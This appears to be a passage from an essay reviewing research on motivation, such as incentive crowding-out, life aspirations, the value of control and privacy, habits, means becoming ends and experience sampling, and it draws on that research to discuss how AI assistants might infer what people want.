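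*The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement* (Goswami, 2016) argues that people who do less of a task after payment stops are just taking a break from it. Participants chose 30 times in a row between a maths problem and a video. The first 8 choices and the last 12 were unpaid. For the 10 in between, one group earned money for each maths problem they chose (5 cents in the standard version). That group chose fewer maths problems just after the payments stopped, but soon returned to their original level or went above it. The dip was smaller when the problems were easier and when the payment was larger. If payment reduced interest by making people feel controlled, we would not expect a larger payment to cause a smaller dip.

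Goswami criticises earlier laboratory studies of adults for measuring behaviour only immediately after a reward ended. The objection is fair for the one-session experiments that Deci began running in 1972. But in the original puzzle study at least a day passed between the paid session and the last one, and in the drawing study the gap was a week or more, which is long enough for children to get over any boredom with felt-tip pens. Goswami also cites field studies in which payments for giving up smoking or for doing well at school had no lasting bad effects. Few people enjoy giving up smoking, so there was little interest for the smoking payments to undermine.

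The results outside the laboratory are also weaker. Lehtivuori combined 42 samples of employees and found almost no correlation between performance pay and interest in the work (r = 0.05). The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) where employees felt the pay was more controlling than informative. These studies were observational, and employers may offer performance pay for some kinds of work more than others.

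Chao's *Demotivating Incentives and Motivation Crowding Out in Charitable Giving* (2017) reported a related effect, that incentives can crowd out people's motivation to give, and Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the finding in 2024. In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues found that people who had earned money for stopping a stopwatch at the right moment later played the game less in their free time than people who had received an unexpected payment. Brain regions that respond to reward were also less active in the first group once the payments stopped. There is good evidence that paying people for an activity can make them do less of it unprompted later. It is much less certain how long this lasts and how often it reflects a change in what they want for its own sake.

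### Life goals and well-being

Researchers have also used self-determination theory to study what people want from life as a whole. In 1993 Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan introduced the Aspiration Index, a questionnaire in which people rate how important each of several life goals is, how likely they are to achieve it and how far they have already achieved it. It now usually covers seven goals. Psychologists class wealth, fame and an attractive image as extrinsic aspirations, and personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and physical health as intrinsic ones, because they expect the intrinsic goals to satisfy the three needs directly.

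*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) combined 105 studies of 70,110 people. Intrinsic aspirations correlated with well-being at 0.24. Extrinsic aspirations correlated with it at 0.02 overall, which was not distinguishable from zero, but at −0.22 in the studies that measured how much people cared about extrinsic goals relative to their other goals.

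The difference comes from how researchers score the questionnaire. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a respondent who rates wealth 5, fame 6 and image 7, and then growth 4, relationships 3, community 4 and health 3. Her extrinsic mean is 6, her intrinsic mean is 3.5, and her mean across all seven goals is 32/7, or 4.57. Her simple extrinsic score is 6. Her relative extrinsic score is 6 − 4.57 = 1.43, which shows that extrinsic goals matter more to her than her goals do on average. Now compare her with an invented respondent who rates each extrinsic goal 6 and each intrinsic goal 7:

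| | Bradshaw and colleagues' respondent | Invented respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic mean (simple score) | 6 | 6 |
| Intrinsic mean | 3.5 | 7 |
| Mean of all seven goals | 4.57 | 6.57 |
| Relative extrinsic score | 1.43 | −0.57 |

Two people can have the same simple score for extrinsic aspirations even though one puts fame and money before her friends and the other wants all three. Bradshaw and colleagues think that striving for any goal tends to be good for people, and that simple scores partly reflect this benefit. In studies that used simple scores, extrinsic aspirations had a small positive correlation with well-being (0.07). The overall correlation of 0.02 combines these studies with the smaller number that used relative scores.

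It would be easy to read −0.22 as showing that wanting money makes people unhappy. But with three extrinsic goals and four intrinsic ones, the relative score is always 4/7 of the gap between the extrinsic and intrinsic means (here 4/7 × 2.5 = 1.43). It rises when someone cares more about wealth, and it also rises when she cares less about her friends. With simple scores, well-being correlated at 0.07 with extrinsic aspirations and at 0.26 with intrinsic ones. Suppose the two means vary equally between people and correlate with each other at 0.5. The gap between them would then correlate with well-being at

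(0.07 − 0.26) / √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = −0.19

This is close to −0.22, even though neither kind of goal is associated with lower well-being on its own. The negative correlation could therefore arise mostly because people who care about growth and relationships have higher well-being. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that giving priority to extrinsic goals is bad, not that the goals are bad in themselves.

A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. In 1995 Kasser and colleagues found that the most materialistic adolescents tended to be the most disadvantaged, so hardship might produce both a wish for money and low well-being. Bradshaw and colleagues could not check this properly because few studies reported people's socioeconomic status. Their title also calls the costs of putting extrinsic goals first "universal", but the studies with relative scores came only from Asia, Eastern Europe and North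 America. Two studies in Romania found no harm from a relative focus on extrinsic goals, and one of them found that people who gave wealth more priority were more satisfied with their lives.

Christopher Niemiec and colleagues followed students over time. After two years, students with mainly extrinsic goals and those with mainly intrinsic goals were equally likely to have achieved their goals, but only people who had achieved intrinsic goals reported greater well-being. Because it tracked the same people, this study is better evidence that fame and money disappoint people who get them, although two years is early to judge a career.

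### Needs, wants and ends

None of this shows which goals people hold as ends. Someone may want fame for its own sake, even though she knows it will probably make her lonely. The Aspiration Index would still count that goal as extrinsic.

Some goals don't fit the division between intrinsic and extrinsic. *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations Using Network Analysis* (Martela, Bradshaw and Ryan, 2019) describes earlier research in which neither spirituality nor hedonism fell clearly on either side. Hedonism here means seeking pleasure, and many philosophers regard pleasure as the most obvious example of an end. Physical health sometimes groups with the extrinsic goals, perhaps because some people diet and exercise mainly for their looks.

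Martela and colleagues added four goals to the existing intrinsic and extrinsic ones and asked two groups of Americans to rate them all. Mastery and self-expression grouped with the intrinsic goals, while power over others and fitting in grouped with the extrinsic ones. As with Reiss's 16 basic desires, these groupings don't show why people want power.

A defender of the theory can reply that all these goals serve the needs. On this view, the woman who wants fame really wants admiration because it makes her feel connected or capable, and she has chosen a poor way to get that feeling. Martela and colleagues accordingly describe fame and money as instrumental outcomes. Researchers can test this reply. If people want something only because it serves a need, they should want it less when they satisfy the need in another way. Martela and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gained autonomy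 became less interested in power. This is good evidence that some people want power partly as a means to running their own lives.

It would take many more results like this to show that the three needs lie behind everything people want. The comparison with nutrients also suggests a different interpretation, that a need may explain why people have certain desires without being what they desire. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C, but they didn't know it existed and were not eating for the sake of it. Similarly, a mother may need relatedness to be well and satisfy that need by looking after her son, while what she wants is for him to flourish. If she could have the same feeling of closeness while her son did badly, she would probably not think she had what she wanted.

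Researchers are also still studying whether the needs are the same everywhere. Howard and Slemp (2026), in *Why We Need a Living Meta-Analysis of Self-Determination Theory*, have collected about 30,000 results from more than 2,000 articles, partly because universality is hard to test with less data. Psychologists classify a goal as intrinsic because they expect it to satisfy needs, and many studies in this field also count need satisfaction as a measure of well-being. Some of the correlation between intrinsic goals and well-being may therefore result from the method.

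### Inferring preferences from rewarded behaviour

When people earn money or points for an activity, a program that infers preferences from behavior will overestimate their interest in it unless it accounts for the reward. For example, a man who does a language lesson just before midnight to keep up a 200-day streak in an app may not care much about the language.

Cao and colleagues' result that two environments can typically reveal a person's whole reward function assumes that she wants the same things in both. Suppose that a puzzle is worth 3 points to a student and a magazine 2, and that being paid for puzzles later reduces their value to her to 1. She chooses puzzles while she is paid and the magazine once the money stops. A program that has data from only these two periods and assumes that her tastes are fixed will infer that she only ever did puzzles for money, even if it accounts for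 the payment. It would also need data from before anyone paid her. If Goswami is right about breaks, waiting a while after the last payment would help too.

How long people keep up an activity is also a poor guide to how much they value its purpose. In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley and colleagues (2025) found that people stuck to their goals better when they were more intrinsically motivated to pursue them, and that increasing this motivation helped them persist. So when someone gives up jogging, the most likely explanation may be that she didn't enjoy it. She may still want to be healthy just as much, and an assistant could suggest swimming instead.

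Designers could also have an assistant aim directly at satisfying people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. It would be less likely to treat overtime or a streak as something people want for its own sake, and it would have a reason to let Alice choose the present. But it would have to measure how well those needs are met. The obvious measure is people's own ratings, which an assistant might raise simply by praising everyone, since praise has been one of the most reliable ways to increase interest ever since Deci's third experiment.

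Aiming to satisfy needs also means accepting a theory of what is good for people, and people can disagree with it about their own lives. Suppose a composer sees almost nobody for two years because she wants to finish a symphony. Her relatedness score would be very low, and an assistant that maximised need satisfaction would keep encouraging her to see people. If she values the symphony for its own sake, the assistant would be wrong about what she wants, even if company would make her happier. An assistant could reasonably treat the low score as a reason to ask her whether the symphony is worth the isolation.

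## Experiments that cut the link between a means and its end

Self-determination theorists count autonomy among people's basic needs, but control over a decision is also useful, because whoever decides can decide in her own favour. An experimenter can separate these two reasons for wanting control by arranging for someone to get the same results with and without it, then finding out what she would give up to have control. This applies the removal test with real money. Researchers have run similar experiments on privacy, generosity and curiosity.

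### What control is worth

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired each principal, who started with the right to run a project, with an agent to whom the principal could give that right. Whoever ran the project chose which version to carry out and how much effort to put in. More effort made success more likely, but whoever was in charge had to pay for it. The principal and the agent earned most from different versions, so the principal had a selfish reason to keep control, but also one to give it up, since the agent would then pay for the effort.

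The experiment first asked each principal to state the lowest effort she would accept from the agent before giving him control of the project. The agent chose his effort without knowing her minimum. If he met it, he ran the project. Otherwise she ran it, with an effort she had already chosen. Under these rules, her best answer is the agent's effort at which keeping control and handing it over are equally good for her.

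Bartling and colleagues then turned both situations into lotteries that nobody controlled. One had the same chances and payoffs, for the principal and another participant, as if the principal ran the project herself. The other had the chances and payoffs she would have faced if the agent had run it with exactly the minimum effort she required. The principal stated the guaranteed amount of money each lottery was worth to her. If she cared only about payoffs, the two amounts should be the same, because she had treated the two situations as equally good.

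Suppose she values the first lottery at 120 points and the second at 140. She refuses to hand over control for anything worth less than 140, although keeping it brings her only 120. Control itself is therefore worth 20 points to her, or about 17 percent of the value of the first lottery. The average in the experiment was 16.7 percent, and a large majority of participants put a positive value on control.

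The lotteries rule out several other explanations, such as dislike of risk and concern for the agent's earnings, because these would also affect how a principal values the matching lottery. But people can give inconsistent answers to different kinds of question, like those who chose one bet but put a higher price on another. A principal who asks for too much effort when she sets a minimum, but then prices the lotteries sensibly, will seem to value control for its own sake even if she doesn't.

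The method also doesn't show why people want control. They may enjoy deciding, enjoy having power over someone else's earnings, or hate being at another person's mercy. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel later ran experiments to separate these motives and found support mainly for a dislike of interference. If they are right, Alice might happily let a coin decide what she has for dinner but resent an assistant that decides for her.

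### Disliking exposure and fearing its consequences

Someone who won't tell a company her income may dislike strangers knowing it, or she may expect the company to charge her more. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, measured the two motives separately. In Lin's model, a person shares a piece of information if

P − c − L > 0

where P is the payment for sharing, c is how much she dislikes sharing it whatever happens next, and L is what she expects to lose because of what the information reveals. L is negative for someone who expects to gain. If a company changes how it uses the data, L changes and c does not.

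Participants first answered a market research survey that included questions about their income, education and children. They learned only afterwards that a smartwatch company wanted the answers and that they could choose which ones to share. The company was fictitious, so no participant had dealt with it before. In one group, each answer a person shared added one percentage point to the chance of winning a gift card, whatever the answer was. L should be zero in this group, so any reluctance to share reflects c. In the other group, the chance was higher if people's answers showed that they had a high income or planned to buy a digital device, and lower if not. The difference between the groups shows the effect of L. Lin also varied the value of the gift card, which made it possible to express c and L in dollars.

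These are some of the results for the first group, after Lin had cleaned the data and kept 2,583 participants across the whole experiment:

| Information | Shared it for nothing | Shared it for payment | Average value of keeping it private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 29% | 53% | $2.37 |
| Income | 36% | 56% | $1.87 |
| Education | 43% | 62% | $1.23 |
| Gender | 50% | 70% | $0.14 |

The averages are small, but people differed a great deal. Lin estimates that a company would have to pay each person $3.82 to get 97.5 percent of them to reveal their income. Some people seem to have liked sharing harmless facts such as their age.

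People's willingness to share data also depended on what the company would do with it. Those who planned to buy a device were more willing to say so when it improved their chances, and those with no such plans were less willing. For income, the two groups did not differ clearly. A company therefore can't assume that everyone who withholds an answer has something to hide, since some people mind being asked. Several participants called the question about their children "improper".

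Lin's figures for c probably include more than a dislike of exposure. In the main analysis, people had to tick a box to share anything, so someone who couldn't be bothered looks like someone who values privacy. If people left the survey when they saw the request, Lin counted them as refusing to share anything. The experiment also removed only one consequence of sharing, and some participants may still have worried about spam or a data leak, even though the screen explained what the company would do.

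A dislike of exposure may also include more than one objection. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* distinguishes objecting to others seeing personal information from objecting to their using or trading it. A man might be embarrassed if a clerk read his medical file, but somewhat indignant, and not embarrassed, if a company sold it unread.

### Generosity without the threat of rejection

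In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. A generous offer may come from a concern for fairness or from fear of rejection. In the dictator game, the second person can't reject the proposal, so whatever the first person still gives must have a motive other than fear of rejection.

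Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues combined many ultimatum experiments in 2004 and found that people offered 40 percent of the money on average. When Christoph Engel did the same for dictator games in 2011, the average gift was about 28 percent, and more than a third of people gave nothing. These figures suggest that fear of rejection accounts for roughly 12 of the 40 points, though the two averages come from different people. Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran both games themselves in 1994 and also found that people offered more in the ultimatum game.

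The 28 percent that remains reflects more than concern for the other person. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues removed another consequence by preventing even the experimenter from knowing who had given what, and about two thirds of dictators then gave nothing. In 2007 John List let some dictators take money from the other person as well as give it, and far fewer of them gave anything. Someone who gives $2 because she wants a stranger to have it should still want to give it when she could take $1 instead. Perhaps many dictators gave a little to avoid making the meanest choice on offer.

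Some people still give when nobody can find out. They may want the stranger to have the money, or they may want to think well of themselves. Secrecy cannot separate these motives, because the giver always knows about the gift.

### Paying to know

Information is useful when it helps someone decide, so researchers test whether people value it for itself by offering information that cannot affect any decision. In a 2010 study by Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter, participants chose between options, one of which was the better bet whatever they learned. Many still paid to find out, before choosing, how likely that option was to be right.

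After running further versions of the experiment, Eliaz and Schotter came to think that people paid to feel more confident about a choice they were going to make anyway, rather than out of curiosity, as the first results might suggest. On this view, the information was still a means to a feeling, even though it could not improve the decision.

People can also dislike information for its own sake. In a study published in 2017, Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff offered students a test for herpes, and roughly one in six gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had the more feared of two types of the virus. The result could have helped them protect themselves and their partners, so its practical value was, if anything, positive. The students who gave up the money must have disliked the prospect of knowing enough to outweigh that value.

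In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka found that thirsty monkeys preferred a signal that showed in advance whether they would get a large or a small drink, even though the signal had no effect on the drink. Researchers can't ask a monkey why it prefers something, but they can change the consequences and observe what it does. Psychologists developed the best-known removal test this way.

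### Making the food unwanted

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to do so to get the food. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a way to check this, called outcome devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then makes the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill or by following the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

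Withholding the pellets in the last step matters because, if they still arrived, the rat could learn from the taste of each one that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without them, the rat has reason to press less only if it knows that the lever used to produce pellets and that it no longer wants them. Rats with moderate training do press less, so for them pressing was a means. After much longer training, rats keep pressing even though they no longer want the pellets.

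Psychologists call the well-trained rats' pressing a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever sets it off without any thought of the food. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained this in terms of reinforcement learning. A rat may work out what an action is worth each time from its likely results, or it may rely on a stored value from past experience. A stored value stays high when the food loses its appeal, until the rat has had a chance to learn otherwise. On this account, the rats keep pressing because the stored value is out of date, so their pressing is not evidence that they find the lever rewarding in itself.

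People also act out of habit. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) borrow the example of a professor who is thinking about his research and heads for his usual entrance, although he knows that builders have closed it. When he notices his mistake, he goes to another door. He clearly didn't want to visit the closed door for its own sake, but a program that inferred his goals from only his first twenty steps might conclude that he did.

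Psychologists have found it hard to create such habits in the laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those trained for three days were less likely to cut back on pressing for that snack. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that training produces habits in people, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some had two practice trials for each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the wires from one wrist. Students who had practiced more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had prevented shocks to that wrist.

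Four laboratories then repeated Tricomi's experiment with more than 300 people. In *Determining the effects of training duration* (2022), Pool, Gera and colleagues report that people pressed less for the snack they no longer wanted, after both moderate and extensive training. They combined their results with the earlier ones and found an adjustment of 0.54 standard deviations after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a difference that could easily have been chance. Further analysis suggested that training did produce habits in people who felt little stress, while stressed people acted habitually from the start. Pool and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so its result needs a separate test.

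Even people who do carry on may not be acting from habit. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a popular laboratory test and found that people who seemed to be acting habitually often knew about the outcomes and could have used that knowledge to guide what they did. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people with compulsive disorders may fail such tests because they are less able to act on their goals, rather than because their habits are unusually strong.

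A few days of pressing keys is very different from years of using the same door, so these failures don't show that habits are rare in ordinary life. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues studied an established habit in 2011 by giving cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they didn't like it. They ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, or in the cinema if they had to use their non-dominant hand.

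The popcorn study suggests how to tell a habit from an end. A habit depends on familiar surroundings and movements, so it should weaken when a researcher changes them. Someone who wants a thing for its own sake should look for another way to get it, as a keen swimmer looks for another pool when hers closes.

### Correcting a belief

Experimenters can test why pupils study by giving them accurate information about what studying leads to. If correcting a belief about a consequence changes someone's choice, they were choosing at least partly for that consequence.

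In a study published in 2010, Robert Jensen told boys at some schools in the Dominican Republic how much more they would earn if they finished secondary school, which many of them had greatly underestimated. Over the next four years, these boys completed between 0.20 and 0.35 more years of school on average than boys at other schools. So at least some of them regarded school partly as a means to higher earnings.

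The poorest boys hardly changed how long they stayed at school. They may have cared less about money, but more likely their families could not afford to keep them there. An unchanged choice after new information is therefore weak evidence that a person values what they chose for its own sake. People may also disbelieve the information, or have another reason that is enough by itself.

In a 2015 study, Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar used the same idea to find out why students at New York University chose their subjects. They asked students what they expected to earn with each degree, told them what graduates really earned, and then asked again. When students' expected earnings in a subject rose, they became somewhat more likely to choose it. But differences in taste explained more of their choices than expected earnings did. "Taste" in such a model means everything the researchers didn't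 measure, so it includes a wish to please one's parents as well as a love of the subject.

This method can separate the taste, belief and value of health that together produced the 4-point gap in the earlier example of Alice's dinners. Suppose she is at first certain that vegetables will keep her healthy. A doctor then convinces her that the chance is only one half, and her preference for vegetables shrinks from 4 points to 0.5. Her belief fell by 0.5 and the gap shrank by 3.5 points, so the health benefit must be worth 3.5 / 0.5 = 7 points to her. Subtracting 7 from the original 4 leaves −3 for taste, so she dislikes the taste of vegetables.

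The calculation requires measuring her belief before and after the doctor's news, and it assumes that the news did not change how vegetables taste to her. That assumption may be false, since the children ate fewer carrots after hearing that carrots would help them count.

### Means that turn into ends

These experiments all treat a person's ends as fixed, but people can come to want something for its own sake that they first wanted as a means. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living, later became a rich banker and still longs for the sea. Allport thought that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. He later distinguished motives that persist mainly through repetition, such as routines and addictions, from interests and values that have become part of who someone is.

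Allport's evidence was mostly examples like the banker, who may miss his youth or his shipmates more than the sea. Consumer researchers have since shown in experiments that a worthless intermediate step can pull people away from what they would otherwise choose. AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarises a study from 2003 by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, who offered students a choice between two tasks:

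| | Six-minute task | Seven-minute task | Most popular choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without points | Vanilla ice cream | Pistachio ice cream | Six minutes (about three quarters) |
| With points | 60 points, enough for vanilla | 100 points, enough for pistachio | Seven minutes (more than half) |

The points could only be exchanged for ice cream, and they left the real choice unchanged. Most people prefer vanilla, and few people like working longer. Yet adding points led many students to work an extra minute for a flavour they would probably have liked less. The longer task may have looked like a better deal because it gave about 14 points a minute, while the shorter one gave 10.

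Hsee and colleagues called this an "illusion of advantage". Spiller and Ariely (2020) mention it alongside a similar mistake about money, in which people respond to the number on a wage or price tag even when its real value is the same. Hsieh (2013), in *Means versus Ends*, found that points had more influence on people who think things can change than on people who think things are fixed. An advertisement that drew attention to the final reward did not make the first group less susceptible to points.

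The students probably hadn't come to value points for their own sake. They seem to have used the points as a proxy for a good bargain, and many might have chosen differently if someone had shown them that 100 points meant a tub of pistachio. Hsieh opens with a better candidate for a means that has become an end, the air miles collected by the frequent flyer in the film *Up in the Air*. He explains that "The miles are the goal," and doesn't care about the things he knows they can buy.

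In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (2018), Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues trace means-ends fusion, the merging of an activity with its goal, to four main causes. For a man who starts running to relieve stress, running and relief are more likely to fuse if he runs after every bad day, if nothing else relieves his stress, if running seems similar to the relief he wants, and if the relief comes during the run instead of the next morning.

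In 2018 Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach found that people became more interested in a task when they received a bonus for it straight away than when they received the same bonus later or not at all. This seems to conflict with Deci's finding that people lose interest in puzzles after being paid to solve them. The two results may be compatible if payment can make people feel controlled but also, when it arrives quickly, make the activity more enjoyable. However, if people report more interest while a bonus is fresh in their minds, that doesn't show they would want the task without it.

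Fusion makes preferences harder to infer. In the theory, a means fuses with its end most easily when the two always occur together and nothing else leads to that end. Under the same conditions, choices can't show whether the person wants the means or the end.

### Is a fused means a mistake?

Whether someone has made a mistake depends partly on how she responds when she learns that the means no longer works. The professor changes direction as soon as he remembers the builders, and a student who realises what her points will buy can pick vanilla next time. Both were pursuing something else all along. The banker already knows that he doesn't need a sailor's wages, and reminding him won't stop him from wanting to go to sea.

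It also matters how the means relates to the original end. *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (Barry Schwartz and Amy Wrzesniewski, 2019) criticises a long tradition in social science that treats this relation as arbitrary. The relation between points and ice cream is arbitrary, since stamps or tokens would do just as well. But a violinist who began practising to please her mother may come to care about playing well, which she can't do by collecting tokens. If she still wanted to play well after her mother died, her desire would be understandable, and she would not seem to be making a mistake.

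A retired trader may keep making money he knows he will never spend, and say that he likes to see the number grow. By the first test, he has acquired a new end. His daughter may think he has forgotten why he wanted money, and Greenberg would probably suspect a value trap. An experiment could show that the trader would still want the money if he could never spend it or leave it to anyone, but more experiments of this kind could not show whether he would be better off wanting something else.

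An assistant can be useful without settling that question, by telling people when a means has stopped serving its purpose and then respecting what they do. If the student changes her mind, the assistant has corrected a mistake. If the trader carries on as before, that is some evidence that the money is now an end for him, although he may instead be acting from habit or have a reason he hasn't mentioned.

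### Better data for preference inference

Developers of AI systems could adapt several of these designs. Lin's experiment randomized whether a consequence was present, and a developer could do the same with the people who compare a chatbot's answers. A random half would be told that a user will follow the advice, and the other half that nobody will act on it. If both groups prefer confident answers, they may simply like confidence. If only the first group does, they expect confidence to lead to something, and the developer should find out whether it does.

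The method for valuing control would suit an assistant that takes over people's decisions. It could ask Alice how much cheaper a holiday would have to be before she let the assistant book it for her. It could also ask what, if someone else had already booked both, she would pay for the holiday she would have chosen herself and for the one the assistant would have chosen. If she insists on a saving of $100 but would pay only $60 more for her own choice than for the assistant's, part of the other $40 may be what choosing is worth to her.

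Correcting beliefs is the easiest design to run, since assistants already give people information and can record what people do next. But an honest assistant can correct only false beliefs. It cannot tell Alice that vegetables are useless just to see whether she likes them. Outcome devaluation can be used even less often, because few people would agree to have something they care about spoiled for better data. Researchers can sometimes wait for it to happen anyway, as when an app removes its streaks and some users continue their lessons.

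Each of these experiments covers only one value, because the experimenter has to know which consequence to remove, find a way to remove it and keep everything else the same. Testing consequences separately can also give the wrong answer. John, who wanted to visit Mary for her car and her dog, would still have gone if only one of them had been there, so two experiments that each removed one would suggest that he cared about neither. The researcher has to test combinations, and ten possible consequences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

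For health, friendship or children, most of those combinations would be impossible or cruel to arrange. Hypothetical questions can cover them, as the survey of 126 aspects of life did, but people may fail to imagine the situation correctly. Researchers could measure how often that happens on something small, by asking people whether they would still share their income if it had no effect on their payment, and then putting them in that position a few weeks later. The error rate for income might not apply to friendship, but using it would be better than assuming that people never get such questions wrong.

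## Experience sampling and moment-by-moment happiness

In experience sampling, psychologists repeatedly ask people how they feel as they go about their lives. Experiments that remove a consequence disturb people's lives, so most involve small things like snacks and gift cards. Psychologists can study work, family life and illness more easily with experience sampling. People's answers show how good each part of a day feels at the time. Whether the answers also show what people want for its own sake depends on whether people want anything besides good experiences in that way.

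### Two ways to record a day

In experience sampling, people report what they are doing and how they feel whenever a phone or beeper prompts them. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used an app that split each person's waking day into intervals, three by default, and sent a prompt at a random moment in each. People answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Random timing matters because people who choose their own moments might report mainly when they have spare time or a complaint.

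Prompts are a nuisance, and they rarely catch uncommon activities. In *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and colleagues introduced a cheaper alternative, the Day Reconstruction Method. People divide the previous day into episodes, write down when each began and ended, what they were doing and who was with them, and rate how they felt. The paper reports that the answers of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, point out that the method still relies on memory.

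According to the Harvard School of Public Health, the questionnaire covers four positive feelings and eight negative ones, each on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 6. Here is part of an invented day for a woman called Ruth, using only her ratings of how happy she felt:

| Episode | Hours | Happiness | Hours × happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Lunch with a friend | 1 | 6 | 6 |
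| Helping her son with homework | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Watching television | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | | 28 |

Ruth's score for the day is 28 / 10 = 2.8. The plain average of the four ratings is 3.5, which is too high because it gives one hour of lunch as much weight as six hours of work. Experience sampling does the weighting automatically, because about six in ten random prompts would reach her at work. The average over many days like this one would also be about 2.8.

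### Experienced and decision utility

Economists usually use "utility" to mean the weight an outcome gets in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility. They distinguish it from experienced utility, the pleasure and pain themselves, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

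People with normal memories can make a similar mistake. In a 1993 experiment, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, but kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule. People remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and they largely ignore how long it lasted. Twenty-one of the participants felt a clear improvement in the last 30 seconds. Their pain averaged 8.5 on a 14-point scale after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If it was worst at 60 seconds, the rule gives 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one. The long trial leaves a better memory,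 even though it contains all the pain of the short trial and more. Seventeen of the 21 chose to repeat the long trial.

The same pattern appeared in a study of colonoscopy patients. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average but varied widely, and their length had almost no correlation (0.03) with how bad patients later said the procedure was. The average of the pain at the worst and last moments correlated with those later ratings at 0.67.

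Nobody in the cold-water experiment wanted pain for its own sake, and participants confirmed this in interviews. But a program that inferred their preferences from their choices would count the extra 30 seconds as something they liked. When Kahneman and colleagues described a long and a short trial side by side, nearly everyone preferred the short one, so the original choice looks more like a mistake than a sensible decision by people who have to live with their memories.

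To say what a person would choose without such mistakes, Kahneman and colleagues define the total utility of an episode as

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, and v converts the ratings to a scale on which they can be added. Ruth's 28 points are a simple version of this sum. They derive the formula from three assumptions. Adding a neutral period changes nothing, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part always improves the whole.

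The order of events therefore makes no difference. A career that starts badly and ends well gets the same total as one with the same moments in reverse. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that hope and disappointment already affect how people feel at each moment, but that reply works only if the trouble with a declining career is how it feels. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also finds philosophical problems with judging periods separately and ignoring their timing. *Back to Kahneman* adds that the ratings must capture everything relevant about how a moment feels, and that episodes that meet such conditions may be hard to find.

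### Enjoying work and wishing to be elsewhere

A question about happiness can miss absorption. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used "flow" to mean the state of being so absorbed in a demanding activity that one loses track of time. People in flow often don't feel happy until afterwards, but they find the state rewarding in itself.

Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, followed 78 workers for a week with experience sampling. A moment counted as flow when its challenges and the person's skills were both high. Most flow occurred at work, yet people were less motivated there than during leisure and more often wished they were doing something else. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggested that people judge what they want by the social convention that work is something to escape from, and overlook how they feel.

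Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, doubted this explanation. They collected about 4,500 reports from 100 employees and measured flow directly, along with other feelings, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Activity | Flow | Stress and worry | Happiness and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 3.01 | 4.92 |
| Active leisure, such as sport or seeing friends | 5.20 | 2.45 | 5.45 |
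| Passive leisure, such as television or resting | 4.33 | 2.34 | 5.24 |

Work produced the most flow, though barely more than active leisure. People were also more stressed and less happy at work than during either kind of leisure, so they had good reason to wish they were elsewhere. Engeser and Baumann add that asking people whether they would rather be doing something else invites them to compare their work with the best alternative they can think of. A woman might therefore say she would rather be on a date than at her desk and still like her job.

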